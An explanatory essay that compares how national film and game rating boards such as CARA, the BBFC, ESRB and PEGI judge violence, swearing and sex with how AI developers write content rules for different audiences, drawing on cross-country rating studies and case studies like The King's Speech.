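# What national film and game ratings teach about AI content rules for different audiences

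## What do rating boards decide, and what do AI content rules decide?

A rating board is a state-run or industry-run body that assigns films or games to age categories in a country or region. The category is the work's age rating, such as PG-13 in an American cinema, 12A in a British one, or PEGI 16 on a game box in Spain. Britain's film board began in 1912 as the British Board of Film Censors and is now the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC). The present American film system began in 1968, and most game boards date from the 1990s and early 2000s. A film or game released worldwide goes through many boards, and they often disagree about it.

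More recently, companies that build generative AI models have begun to write AI content rules. These rules set what a model may produce when someone asks it for text or images. Like the boards, the companies have to decide how much violence, swearing or sex is acceptable, for whom and in what setting.

### What a board receives

A rating board judges a finished work. The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), which rates films in the United States, is part of the Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade body. Under the association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), CARA issues a rating only after its raters have watched the completed film. The chairperson may give an opinion on a script or a few scenes beforehand, but the raters do not consider it. The rating covers only the version they watched. The BBFC applies the same principle to discs, where even a new audio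 commentary can create a version that needs its own certificate.

Games fit this procedure less well because a game can run past fifty hours and what happens in it depends on the player. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which covers North America, its raters therefore do not play a game before rating it. They rely on what the publisher discloses. According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire about its content, context, reward systems and player control, and sends a video that must include the most extreme material. At least three trained raters review the video. ESRB staff play many games after release to check that the disclosure was complete, and a publisher that left something out can be fined up to $1 million.

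Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), the rating system for most of Europe, does more of its checking before release. The publisher completes a file that generates a provisional rating, and under PEGI's code of conduct an independent administrator then reviews the whole product before approving it. The administrators are NICAM in the Netherlands and the Games Rating Authority in Britain. Their staff play the games, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026), the notes of a briefing for European online-safety workers. Most download-only games instead get a rating immediately from a questionnaire, and any human check comes later.

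### What a board returns

A rating board's main product is the age rating. It usually comes with a content descriptor, a short label giving the reason for the rating, such as "violence" or "bad language". Descriptors can leave out some of a work's content. CARA lists only the material strong enough to earn the rating, so an R film with a descriptor for sexual content alone may also contain violence that would have fitted PG-13. ESRB's *Rating Categories* likewise says that descriptors are incomplete and relative to the rating category. Parents have also had little information about what CARA's descriptors mean. Deseret News (2025) reported that the Motion Picture Association had disclosed few details of its method before it published an online guide to every common descriptor.

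ESRB adds a third element, a notice about features such as open chat between players or purchases with real money. These notices do not affect the age rating. PEGI treated purchases similarly until June 2026, when it began to let some of these features raise the age rating.

A board may also ask for changes. The BBFC can make a rating conditional on cuts. The ESRB doesn't order changes, so a publisher can either accept the rating it gives or alter the game and resubmit it. The practical pressure can be much the same, since a publisher that wants a lower rating has to remove the content that prevents it.

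Some boards can decline to rate a work. Australia calls this refused classification, and it makes selling the work unlawful. British law gives the games body a comparable power over extreme content, and a refusal there also prohibits sale, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In Germany, the games board, the Unterhaltungssoftware Selbstkontrolle (USK), must withhold a rating from a boxed game that meets the criteria for the federal list of media harmful to young people. One of USK's tests is whether violence dominates the entire gameplay. Adults in Germany may still buy an unrated game, but shops may not sell it to minors. CARA has no equivalent power. Its strictest rating is NC-17, and a producer outside the Motion Picture Association can turn the rating down and release the film unrated.

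### What force the result has

An advisory rating informs parents and leaves the choice to them. A restrictive rating bars sale or admission below a certain age. Most boards issue both, and their scales change from advisory to restrictive somewhere in the middle. Besides the boards already introduced, the table includes Japan's Computer Entertainment Rating Organization (CERO) and the Australian Classification Board, a government body that rates both films and games.

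| Board | Covers | Who rates | Categories | Advisory or restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA | Films, US | Parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry | G, PG, PG-13, R, NC-17 | First three advisory; R and NC-17 restrictive, through cinemas |
| BBFC | Films and video, UK | The board's own staff | U, PG, 12A (cinema), 12 (video), 15, 18, R18 | U and PG advisory; 12A admits under-12s with an adult; the rest restrictive |
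| ESRB | Games, North America | At least three trained raters (boxed games) | E, E10+, T, M, AO | Voluntary system; most large shops restrict M and AO |
| PEGI | Games, most of Europe | NICAM and the Games Rating Authority, from the publisher's file | 3, 7, 12, 16, 18 | Varies by country |
| USK | Games, Germany | Youth-protection experts with a representative of the German states | 0, 6, 12, 16, 18 | Restrictive by law for boxed games, from 6 upwards |
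| CERO | Games, Japan | Trained reviewers from outside the games industry | A, B, C, D, Z | A to D advisory; Z (18 and over) restrictive, mainly through shops |
| Australian Classification Board | Films and games, Australia | Government-appointed members, chosen to represent the community | G, PG, M, MA 15+, R 18+, X 18+ (films only) | First three advisory; the rest restrictive by law |

The "who rates" column matters because different raters answer different questions. CARA recruits parents who have a child between five and fifteen when they join. These parents vote for the rating they think most American parents would give, and a simple majority decides, according to CARA's *Frequently asked questions*, so they are predicting public opinion. The German criteria are based on child development, for instance on whether players of a given age can distance themselves from what happens on screen.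 For this reason alone, two boards could agree on every fact about a game and still rate it differently.

The last column also leaves out a good deal of variation. PEGI prints the same symbols on games across about forty countries, but their legal effect depends on national law. In Britain, a shop commits an offence if it sells a PEGI 12, 16 or 18 game to a child below that age, while PEGI 3 and 7 are advisory, according to Trading Standards Wales' *Video recordings and games for sale and hire*. In Poland, all the ratings are informational. A Polish seller has no right to refuse to sell a game to a minor because it is rated 18, according to *What is PEGI?* by the law firm KG Legal.

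Even within one country, the legal force of a film's rating can depend on how people watch it. A feature film needs a BBFC rating to play in a British cinema unless the local authority that licenses the cinema permits it without one. Local Trading Standards officers enforce the Video Recordings Act 1984, which covers films on disc and carries criminal penalties. The law does not require ratings on streaming services, but the government recommends BBFC ratings and many platforms insist on them.

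American ratings rest on private arrangements. A cinema that turns a fifteen-year-old away from an R-rated film is following its own policy, not a federal law, and the big studios have agreed to submit every film they release in theatres for rating. The ESRB system for games is also voluntary, but every console maker requires a rating. Shops appear to take the ratings seriously, as ESRB cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that they stop 87% of unaccompanied children who try to buy a Mature game. A voluntary system can therefore still be restrictive, but much depends on whether the main sellers take part. PEGI has a gap here, since neither Apple's store nor Steam, the largest shop for PC games, requires its ratings.

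When a rating is only advisory, its effect depends on parents. In a survey presented by PEGI (2026), half of the European parents who recognised the PEGI labels said they always followed them when buying games for their children. A quarter said they used the labels but did not always follow them, and 17% said they ignored them. Because parents were reporting their own behaviour, these figures probably overstate slightly how often they follow the labels.

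### How an AI content rule works

A generative model produces something new for each request, so there is no finished work to submit for rating, and its developer has to decide in advance how it should respond. Developers mainly do this by writing a policy, training the model to follow it, letting the businesses that use the model add instructions, and putting filters around the model.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a written policy called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, such as one on helping to build a bomb, and they apply whatever anyone asks. Defaults are the model's best guess at what people want when they have not specified it, and users and developers can change them. When instructions conflict, the model should put OpenAI's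 first, then developers', then users'. For unclear cases, the policy offers lists of considerations and short worked examples. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the right response is to write the plan without a lecture on ethics.

Developers train a model to follow the policy by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding answers that fit. They may also teach it to reason about the policy before it replies, but the results are imperfect. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind policy changes, that it cannot cover every situation, and that a model can learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason and then make mistakes in new situations. The company also writes the policy slightly ahead of what its models do, usually by up to three months. A published AI content rule is therefore partly a statement of intent, and only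 testing can show how closely the model follows it.

The operator, the business or developer that builds a product on the model, gives the next set of instructions. An operator running a homework service for schools can tell the model to keep violence out of its stories, while one running a tool for horror writers can ask for more gore than the model would produce by default. Both have to stay within the provider's hard rules.

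Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check a user's request before it reaches the main model or the answer before it reaches the user, and can block either. A filter can catch a failure that training didn't prevent, but one that checks each message in isolation may also block a harmless scene in a novel because it resembles a threat. OpenAI treats this kind of monitoring and enforcement as part of the product and leaves the details out of its public Model Spec, which covers only the model. The Model Spec therefore doesn't fully describe what ChatGPT users will encounter.

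Two kinds of AI content rule are especially relevant to the comparison with age ratings. A contextual rule treats the same material differently depending on its purpose or setting. Under OpenAI's default against abusive language, for example, the model should not insult people unprompted, but it should generally oblige a user who asks for a comic roast. An audience-aware rule depends on who the user is. It might have a model write a graphic murder scene for an adult novelist and a milder version for a fourteen-year-old. The Model Spec has a section of extra safeguards for users under eighteen.

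Rating boards have long experience of judging both context and audience. Raters weigh context when they decide whether a violent scene belongs in a 12 or a 15, and the age category is a rule about audience, which a cashier or a parent then applies. With a chatbot, both judgements have to happen within the conversation, often with little evidence of who is asking or why.

The boards have also left an unusually useful record, because they have often judged the same film or game separately and reached different results. What can people who write content rules for AI models learn from a century of these differences?

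## How differently do countries weigh violence, swearing and sex?

In the late 1990s, the American board gave a PG-13 to both the monster film *Godzilla* and the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding*. Sweden's board opened the comedy to everyone but set a minimum age of 11 for *Godzilla*, while Australia's gave *Godzilla* a PG and the comedy a stronger M. *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* (Leenders and Eliashberg, 2011) uses these two films to introduce a comparison of nine countries. Two films can't establish much about national taste, but several researchers have matched the ratings of hundreds or thousands of films with records of their content.

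### How closely ratings follow content

In 2014, Price, Palsson and Gentile studied more than 1,000 films reviewed by Screen It or Kids in Mind, American services that itemise a film's content for parents. They estimated how much weight each country gave to violence, profanity and sex when it assigned a mature rating. Among English-speaking countries, the United States put the most weight on profanity and the least on violence. Across all the countries, the United States and the Asian countries put the most weight on sex, while the Scandinavian countries put the least on sex and the most on violence.

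In *Which countries care most about sex in movies?* (2024), the film-industry researcher Stephen Follows used a larger collection of 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023, with ratings from 44 countries. He numbered each country's rating categories from the mildest upwards, scored the films for sexual content and calculated the Pearson correlation between the ratings and the scores. A correlation of 1 means that ratings rise exactly in step with the content, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. He did the same for swearing in *Which countries are most offended by swearing in films?* and for violence in a third article. The table gives the figures he quotes for some of the countries, with a dash where he quotes none.

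| Country | Violence | Swearing | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.74 | – | 0.25 |
| Sweden | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Denmark | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 0.54 | – | 0.52 |
| United Kingdom | 0.50 | – | 0.44 |
| United States | – | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| South Africa | – | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Ireland | – | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Japan | – | – | 0.59 |
| Singapore | 0.37 | – | 0.56 |
| Germany | – | – | 0.28 |
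| France | – | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Italy | 0.38 | 0.32 | – |

Sweden has the sharpest contrast, with about 50% of the variation in ratings associated with violence and under 3% with sex (these shares are squared correlations). Both studies found the Scandinavian pattern, and both found that swearing matters a great deal in the United States. They agree less about how American raters treat sex. Follows's figure for the United States is the same as Britain's and lower than Ireland's or Canada's, while Price and colleagues put the United States at the top with the Asian countries.

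### What a correlation leaves out

Follows's figures are correlations, which measure how consistently ratings rise with the content. A board can penalise violence heavily and still produce a low correlation, so the figures don't strictly measure how much countries care, though his titles suggest they do.

Suppose two boards rate the same four films. Board A starts at age 10, adds one year for each point of violence and ignores sex. Board B starts at age 0, adds three years for each point of violence and another six if the film has a sex scene.

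| Film | Violence score | Sex scene | Board A's age | Board B's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | No | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | No | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | No | 13 | 9 |

Board B gives violence three times as much weight as Board A does, but its ratings correlate less closely with violence (0.63, compared with 1.00 for Board A). The difference comes from the first film, which Board B gives a fairly high age rating for a reason unrelated to violence.

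The real figures may show a similar effect. Sweden's raters hardly react to sex, so it does little to weaken the correlation between their ratings and violence. American raters react strongly to swearing and sex, which would weaken that correlation however seriously they took violence. Some of Scandinavia's lead on violence could therefore come from its indifference to sex. That probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since Price and colleagues set out to measure the weight raters give violence and put Scandinavia in the same place. The difference between correlation and weight might also explain why they and Follows disagree about sex in American ratings.

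Correlations between content and ratings also tend to be low when a board gives most films the same rating, because the ratings then vary little. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) compared ratings of the same films in ten countries. The most common rating covered 72% of the films tested in France, compared with 49% in the United States and 31% in Brazil. In Britain, the most common cinema rating in 2024 was 15, at 41% (Advanced Television, *BBFC classifies highest number of cinema films ever*, 2025). France's figures for both swearing and sex may be low partly because its board rarely uses its other ratings.

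Follows seems to have reconsidered this. In an earlier version of the violence article, he took low correlations in Italy, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as a sign of "more lenient standards". In the current version, he writes only that ratings in these countries follow the level of violence less closely. That is the safer reading, because a strict board can also have a low correlation. If a board gave every film an 18, its ratings would have no correlation with violence at all.

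Some kinds of content also often appear in the same films. Gangster films tend to have both shootings and swearing, so if a board cared only about shootings, its ratings would still correlate somewhat with swearing. Follows tested each kind of content separately, so his figures don't account for this overlap.

### Which boards are strictest overall?

Leenders and Eliashberg were more interested in overall strictness. They collected ratings of mainstream films, mostly from Hollywood, released between April 1996 and the end of 2000. They converted each rating to the youngest age at which a child could watch without a parent, so PG-13 became 13 and R became 17. They then compared American ratings with another country's for films that had played in both.

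| Country | Films shared with the US | Mean age there | Mean US age, same films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 156 | 13.07 | 13.94 |
| United Kingdom | 135 | 12.81 | 13.91 |
| Germany | 136 | 10.76 | 13.87 |
| Sweden | 107 | 10.61 | 14.23 |
| Hong Kong | 73 | 10.38 | 14.58 |
| Spain | 122 | 7.70 | 13.87 |
| Italy | 26 | 2.69 | 14.54 |
| France | 93 | 1.55 | 14.04 |

Every other board was more lenient than the American one, although the Australian gap is small enough that it may be due to chance. Some countries might have shown cut versions, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only films with the same running time in both countries and found similar gaps.

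Part of the French gap comes from the way the researchers turned ratings into ages. The French scale has nothing between "all audiences" and 12, so if the board thinks a film is a little strong for six-year-olds, it has to choose between 0 and 12. The same film might get a PG in America. Leenders and Eliashberg count a PG as 10 because boards told them by telephone that they use that age as a benchmark. But PG and PG-13 are only advisory, while a French 12 bars younger children. Sweden's scale stops at 15, so a film rated R in America, which counts as 17, will always get a rating at least two years lower in Sweden.

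The French numbers also seem to contain a mistake. The lowest French restriction is 12, so a mean of 1.55 across 93 films allows for at most twelve restricted films (93 × 1.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 12), which leaves at least 87% open to everyone. But elsewhere in the same article, Leenders and Eliashberg report that France opened 66% of films to everyone and reserved 24% for ages 14 and over, which would put the mean at 5 or higher. They also report that 19% of films in Italy were open to everyone, while the Italian mean of 2.69 implies at least 81%, so someone may have swapped the shares of open and restricted films. Even with a mean of 5, France would be far milder than the United States, so the ranking is probably right, but the gap of twelve and a half years is unreliable.

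Nayeem and colleagues avoid the conversion problem by keeping each country's ratings on its own scale. They tested whether language models could predict each country's rating from a film's subtitles, and France was the hardest to predict. Nine models got the French rating right 32% of the time on average. Giving every film the most common French rating would have been right 72% of the time, and only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did better, at 74%. When the models got a French rating wrong, it was too strict about 95% of the time. Films aren't normally rated without seeing the images, as the models had to do, but the results suggest that asking a model to apply a French standard may not be enough to make it do so.

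### What makes a board strict?

To explain the differences, Leenders and Eliashberg fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor adds to the minimum age when the others stay the same. In outline, it is:

minimum age = the film's own baseline + content + type of board + national culture + error

The content measures were yes-or-no flags taken from the reasons the Motion Picture Association publishes for its ratings. A flag for violence added 3.0 years to the minimum age, gore added 2.6 and sex added 1.7. Bad language added only 0.8, which is too small to distinguish statistically from zero. These are averages over all nine countries, so they can't show whether Sweden and the United States treat violence differently. Still, the small average effect of bad language fits other evidence that American raters are unusually concerned about swearing.

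The flags are crude, because a PG film and an R film can both carry one for violence. Language was the most common flag, appearing on 150 films, so it did little to separate mild films from harsh ones. A flag for "sensuality" was associated with a minimum age 1.75 years lower. Leenders and Eliashberg suggest that some boards may consider sensuality harmless or even good for younger viewers. A simpler explanation is that American raters use the word for gentler scenes, so the flag marks a milder film.

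All three research projects also relied largely on American and British descriptions of the films. Price and colleagues used American review services. Follows used several databases and material from the American and British boards themselves, which could make those two boards look more consistent than the rest. An American reviewer counts the swear words in the English soundtrack, but an Italian board may be watching a dubbed version in which a translator has toned them down. When Leenders and Eliashberg checked for this by leaving out films flagged for language, the gaps between countries barely changed. This suggests that dubbing explains little of the difference in overall strictness, but it doesn't show how Italian raters would have reacted to the original words.

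Standards also change over time. Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004) reports that Harvard researchers found significantly more violence, sex and profanity on average in American films of 2003 than in films with the same rating a decade earlier. The nine-country figures come from the middle of that period. Follows combined more than twenty years of ratings, so a board that relaxed its standards partway through would look inconsistent in his figures even if it had applied them carefully every year.

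The largest effect in the regression was that boards with experts in fields such as paediatrics or psychology set age ratings 8.3 years lower than boards made up only of parents or other lay people. Leenders and Eliashberg had predicted that expert boards would be more lenient, because earlier research found that lay people tend to think about the worst case and that lay jurors punish more harshly than professional judges. Larger boards were stricter, by about 0.2 years for each extra member. Industry representatives made no clear difference.

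But only France and Italy had experts on their boards. They were also the two most lenient countries, so anything else they had in common could equally explain the result, including a scale with no category between "everyone" and 12 or 14. The regression uses only nine boards to estimate the effects of experts, industry involvement, board size and three aspects of national culture, so the effect of experts is less certain than the 1,076 ratings make it look. Spain had no experts and was still lenient, which Leenders and Eliashberg attribute to a public dislike of censorship after the dictatorship. The effect of a country's history could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of its board.

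They nevertheless suggest that a government wanting stricter ratings could enlarge its board and appoint more lay people. The evidence isn't strong enough to support this. A better test would compare one board's ratings before and after it brought in experts, with its scale unchanged.

Stricter ratings appear to cost film companies money, at least at first. In the nine-country data, films with a higher minimum age took less on their opening weekend. The estimated drop for a difference of four years, as between PG-13 and R, is about 18%. There was no significant effect over a film's whole run in cinemas. Price and Palsson, working with another student at Brigham Young University, had earlier found a larger effect in the United States, using nearly 3,000 films. Deseret News' *Y. study finds R rating lowers movie profits* (2010) quotes Palsson's lower estimate of a 25% loss from an R, while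 KSL's *Study: Movie revenue tied to rating* gives 40% for films on the border between PG-13 and R. It is hard to know how much of the loss the rating itself causes, since some people may stay away because of the content. Either way, distributors have a reason to care which kinds of content each country rates strictly.

### Harm or offence?

Price and colleagues call the American approach "puzzling". They argue that violence has the strongest evidence of harm to children of the three kinds of content, yet the United States gives it less weight than any other English-speaking country does. If ratings exist to prevent harm, Scandinavia has the right priorities, which are the reverse of the American ones.

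CARA's raters vote as they think most parents would, which helps explain the American order. The Motion Picture Association commissioned a survey of 1,500 parents, and PSB Insights reported in *Motion Picture Association (MPA): American parents' views of movie ratings in 2022* that they worried most about graphic sex, nudity, sexual assault, hard drugs, suicide and one racial slur. They were more divided about violence in PG-13 films, where their answers depended on the weapon, how graphic the scene was and the amount of violence. Raters trying to predict these parents' opinions will be tougher on sex than on a typical gunfight.

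But the ratings may influence parents' opinions. *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG 13 Movies* (2018) cites surveys in which parents had become more accepting of film violence. It suggests that PG-13 films encourage this acceptance by leaving out the blood and suffering that would upset people and earn an R. If so, the board has helped form the opinions it is trying to predict, and a survey showing that parents agree with the ratings is weaker evidence for the ratings than it appears.

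France also rates films by the harm they could do to minors, but its ratings differ from Scandinavia's and are among the most lenient in every comparison here. The French film commission's job is to protect children and teenagers from films that could damage their personality or development, according to an official report published by Vie publique. The legal text translated by French Business Law reserves the strictest measures for scenes of sex or extreme violence that could seriously disturb minors or that make violence look attractive or trivial. The French and the Swedes could both be trying to protect children but disagree about what children need protection from.

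In *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings*, Walsh and Gentile described violent and sexual media together as a significant public health risk. They linked violent content to aggression, and sexual content to teenage pregnancy and sexually transmitted disease. The most direct evidence on violence comes from laboratory experiments, in which people who have just watched a violent clip behave more aggressively than people who have watched something else. But these experiments measure behaviour over a short time in an artificial setting, and critics doubt that we can learn much from them about violence outside the laboratory.

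In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) compared the number of assaults in the United States on days when more or fewer people went to violent films, using blockbusters from 1995 to 2004. For every extra million people in the audience, violent crime between 6 p.m. and midnight fell by 1.1% to 1.3%. One reason is that people can't get into a fight elsewhere while they are sitting in a cinema. In the working paper, Dahl and DellaVigna also found signs that filmgoers drank less. They estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend, and they found no rise in crime over the following three weeks.

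This result is compatible with the laboratory work, though it is often taken as a rebuttal. Dahl and DellaVigna found indirect evidence that violent films make people more aggressive, but the effect was smaller than the benefit of keeping them away from more dangerous ways of spending the evening. Their method also couldn't measure long-term effects, which matter most for a child who grows up watching such films. The seminar abstract for *Advertising, Movies and Crime* describes a later analysis of separate local markets, in which violent films were associated with more crime in some places, less in others and no clear change in the rest.

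At least one study contradicts the view that violent games harm young players. *It's Double Edged* found that adolescents who played violent games scored higher on moral reasoning than players who avoided them, while "mature" content was associated with lower scores. This doesn't show that violent games improve moral reasoning, since more mature teenagers may simply choose different games. The result is still a difficulty for the view that violence should always be the top concern.

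Price and colleagues can accept most of this. They claim only that there is better evidence of harm from violence than from sex or swearing, and a study of Saturday-night assaults doesn't contradict that. But boards can't use the research to decide whether a particular fight scene belongs at 11 or at 15, because nobody has measured what happens to a child who sees it four years early. They have to use their own judgement, which local ideas about decency can influence.

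National differences therefore seem to come more from what people find offensive than from what harms children. Swedish and American raters can read the same studies, so the studies alone can't explain why they rank sex and violence so differently. Children in some countries may be at greater risk, and Leenders and Eliashberg suggest something like this for individualistic societies, but they couldn't observe it. *Evidence that digital game players neglect age classification systems* describes national systems as products of politics, culture and religion, used both to protect people from material they find offensive and to decide what is suitable for minors.

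Countries differ only up to a point. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* reports a survey in which people in different countries largely agreed about which kinds of harmful online material were the most and least serious. They disagreed more about the kinds in between, and most of all about the sale of marijuana.

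## How does a swear word or a violent scene become an age rating?

The American and British film boards, CARA and the BBFC, both limit strong swearing in films that young teenagers can see without an adult. CARA starts by counting the words, while the BBFC sets no number and looks at how the characters use them.

### Counting the words

Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, a single use of one of the "harsher sexually-derived words", such as the F-word, means at least a PG-13 if the word is purely an expletive. A second use requires an R, and so does a single use in a sexual sense. CARA's raters can still give the film a PG-13 by a special vote if two-thirds of them believe most American parents would accept that rating, because of the context or because the words are inconspicuous.

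An exception takes more votes than an ordinary rating, which needs only a simple majority. In NBC Los Angeles' *How Many F-Bombs Trigger an R Rating?*, CARA's chair, Kelly McMahon, said that at least five raters must see each film. With five raters, an ordinary rating needs three votes and an exception needs four.

McMahon said that exceptions usually involve a word repeated within a short time or used in an emotional scene, and that a film with more than three uses probably couldn't stay at PG-13. CARA's guide for parents, *Common Descriptor Elements*, similarly allows for one use at PG-13 and "possibly one or two more". The practical limit is therefore nearer three than the one given in the main rule. McMahon also said that a sexual use brings an automatic R, although the written rule appears to allow an exception there too.

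A limit on the number of swear words also depends on how raters classify each word. CARA used to treat "motherf**ker" as a sexual word, so a single use meant an R. McMahon said that people now use it mainly as an expletive, and a PG-13 film may contain it once under the unchanged one-use limit.

Outsiders can't easily tell when the raters have made an exception, because CARA keeps their ballots confidential. The descriptor gives a hint, but not the raters' reasons. At PG-13, "brief strong language" usually means one F-word, while "some strong language" may mean several, or one among a lot of milder swearing.

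### Judging how characters use the words

The BBFC calls the F-word "strong language" and allows it at 12A depending on context and frequency. According to the BBFC's guide to language, its staff consider how a character says the word and how often it occurs for the length of the work, so they may allow fewer uses in a television episode than in a feature film. They may also consider who is speaking, since parents worry that children will copy what they hear. Bleeping a word doesn't lower the rating if viewers can still identify it.

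These criteria follow what the public told the board. In research for the BBFC's *Use of strong language is on the rise*, people cared more about how someone says a word than about the word itself. They objected most to swearing that was aggressive, sexual or aimed at a particular person, especially by men towards women.

The guide describes several decisions in enough detail to compare them with the American count. The last column shows the lowest rating the count would allow, before any vote on an exception.

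| Film | Language | How the characters use it | BBFC rating | American count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini Man* | One "motherf**ker" | Quietly, to explain an acronym | 12A | PG-13 |
| *23 Walks* | Seven F-words | Mostly by a man angry with himself | 12A | R |
| *Moffie* | Ten C-words | By a drill sergeant abusing young conscripts | 18 | R |

*23 Walks*, a gentle romance between two older people, has seven F-words. Five come in one scene, in which the man hits a bush with a branch and curses his own behaviour. Of the other two, one is a comic whisper and one is a quick outburst of frustration. In *Moffie*, a drama about national service in apartheid South Africa, the sergeant uses the word to humiliate frightened men. Counting F-words puts both films at R, while the BBFC places them two categories apart, which seems much closer to what a twelve-year-old would experience.

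The drawback is that nobody could have predicted the 12A for *23 Walks* from the guidelines alone. The BBFC acknowledges that seven uses of strong language is more than it typically allows at that rating, yet the film's content advice still describes the language as "infrequent". A director finishing a similar film with nine uses would have to ask the board whether that was too many.

### Violence is harder to count

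Neither board sets a numerical limit on violence. A PG-13 film may contain realistic violence, or extreme or persistent violence, but generally not both. CARA's guide for parents gives examples. At PG, guns appear rarely and viewers generally don't see bullets hit anyone. At PG-13, there may be some blood, but the camera doesn't linger on it. At R, the injuries are usually obvious.

The BBFC's approach is similar but takes in more of the attitude behind the violence. Apart from fictional settings, which the next section covers, its main considerations are these:

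| Tends to raise the rating | Tends to lower it |
|---|---|
| Dwelling on a victim's pain | Little detail of the injury |
| Callousness, or characters who enjoy causing pain | Punishment of the violence |
| Methods that viewers could easily copy | A comic tone |
| Glamorous treatment of knives and other accessible weapons | A medical cause for blood or wounds |
| Abuse at home or school, where children should feel safe | Violence that occurs rarely in the work as a whole |

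Two examples from the BBFC's guide to violence show how these considerations combine. In *Wonka*, an incompetent policeman repeatedly pushes the hero's head into a fountain, delivering his warning while Wonka is underwater and can't hear it. The film cuts away before his truncheon lands. The comedy kept the film at PG, but the dunking was too detailed for a U and would be dangerous to copy. In *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood*, the climax is also darkly comic, but a man slams a woman's head into walls and furniture until much of her face has caved in. The BBFC gave the film an 18 because a 15 doesn't allow a sustained focus on inflicting pain.

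Both boards are more lenient when a film leaves out the injuries. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid upsetting children, but it also lets a film include many shootings as long as it shows little blood. The British criteria about callousness and enjoyment could catch some of these films, but they are the hardest to apply consistently because two people can easily disagree about whether a hero is being callous.

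### One film under both systems

In *The King's Speech* (2010), King George VI's speech therapist encourages him to swear to help him get past his stammer, and the king responds with a stream of F-words. Little else in the film would trouble a parent.

In the United States, the film received an R. Its distributor, The Weinstein Company, appealed and lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The MPAA makes good on 'Blue Valentine'* (2010). The newspaper called the scene "totally benign" and quoted its earlier view that the board should stop counting curse words. The therapy scene resembles the exceptions McMahon later described, since the king repeats the word quickly and the moment is emotional, but he says it far more than three times. The ballots are secret, so the public doesn't know how close the raters came to making an exception.

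The British board (BBFC) also began with a restrictive rating. According to HeyUGuys' *LFF 2010 The King's Speech vs the BBFC* (2010), it gave the film a 15 on 15 October 2010, then lowered the rating to 12A within days after the distributor appealed. Under the guidelines at the time, strong language at 12A had to be infrequent, but the board was not to apply its criteria "in an over literal way" if the result would confound the audience's expectations. The BBFC explained that the swearing came in two isolated scenes, at the therapist's prompting, and was neither aggressive nor aimed at anyone. The new rating came with the advice "Contains strong language in a speech therapy context".

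The 12A looks right, but the BBFC had decided against it a few days earlier, with the same film and the same guidelines. It changed the rating after its president and director considered the case. A producer with a less prominent film might reasonably wonder whether they would do the same for that film.

*Made in Dagenham*, a film about women at a car factory who campaign for equal pay, also received a 15, and the board refused to lower it. According to the critic Simon Dillon, its producer, Stephen Woolley, complained that it contained the same amount of swearing as *The King's Speech*, and that the board had favoured a respectable film for middle-class audiences over one about working-class women. In the board's defence, the film site i-Flicks points out that characters in *Made in Dagenham* direct their swearing at other people. The BBFC's criteria clearly support that distinction. But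 a standard based on context leaves room for suspicion that a count of swear words doesn't, because Woolley couldn't check whether the board would have excused factory workers for swearing harmlessly.

In America, the distributor changed the film, and the MPAA rated the new version PG-13. Sperling (2011), in *MPAA awards PG-13 rating to alternative version of 'The King's Speech'*, cited a source who said the new version muted the F-words, while Screen Daily understood that the edit had reduced their number. The MPAA waived a rule that would have kept the film out of cinemas for 90 days between versions. If the edit muted the words, it would probably have made little difference under the BBFC's present policy, because viewers could still have worked out what the king was saying.

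Colin Firth, who played the king, opposed the change because he thought the scene served a purpose. The PG-13 version doesn't seem to have attracted many new viewers. Kaufman (2011) reported in *PG-13 cut of 'The King's Speech' doesn't attract broader audience* that it took $1.2 million in its first weekend, compared with $1.6 million for the R version a week earlier. It played in slightly fewer cinemas, and takings per cinema fell by about 21%. But the film had already been out for months, and takings normally fall from week to week, so the PG-13 version might have slowed the decline a little.

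### Whose opinion do the criteria follow?

Both boards say they follow public opinion, but they consult the public differently. The BBFC revises its guidelines every four to five years after a large consultation. For the latest consultation, described in BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024), researchers consulted 12,000 people during 2023 through an online survey, focus groups and screenings. Teenagers watched films together at "film parties". The material participants reacted to included 33 complete films and 151 clips.

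The results moved the standards in both directions from May 2024:

- **Stricter:** Intense violence may now get a higher rating in any category. Sex scenes that would have been a 12A under the 2019 guidelines are more likely to be a 15. Insults with sexual or misogynistic overtones, such as "bitch", may also need a higher rating.
- **More lenient:** A 12A film can show some cannabis use if it is brief and unglamorous. The board also relaxed its treatment of solvent misuse, on which it had expert advice as well as public support, and of some sexual jokes on the border between 15 and 18.

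Under the BBFC's guidelines, when research on harm is inconclusive or contradictory, the board relies on its own experience and expertise and considers whether broad public opinion would find the material clearly unacceptable for the age group concerned. Research rarely settles whether a scene belongs at 12 or 15, so this provision probably matters in a large share of difficult cases. It lets the board be cautious without proof of harm, but it can also let public taste decide a question that the board presents as one of protection.

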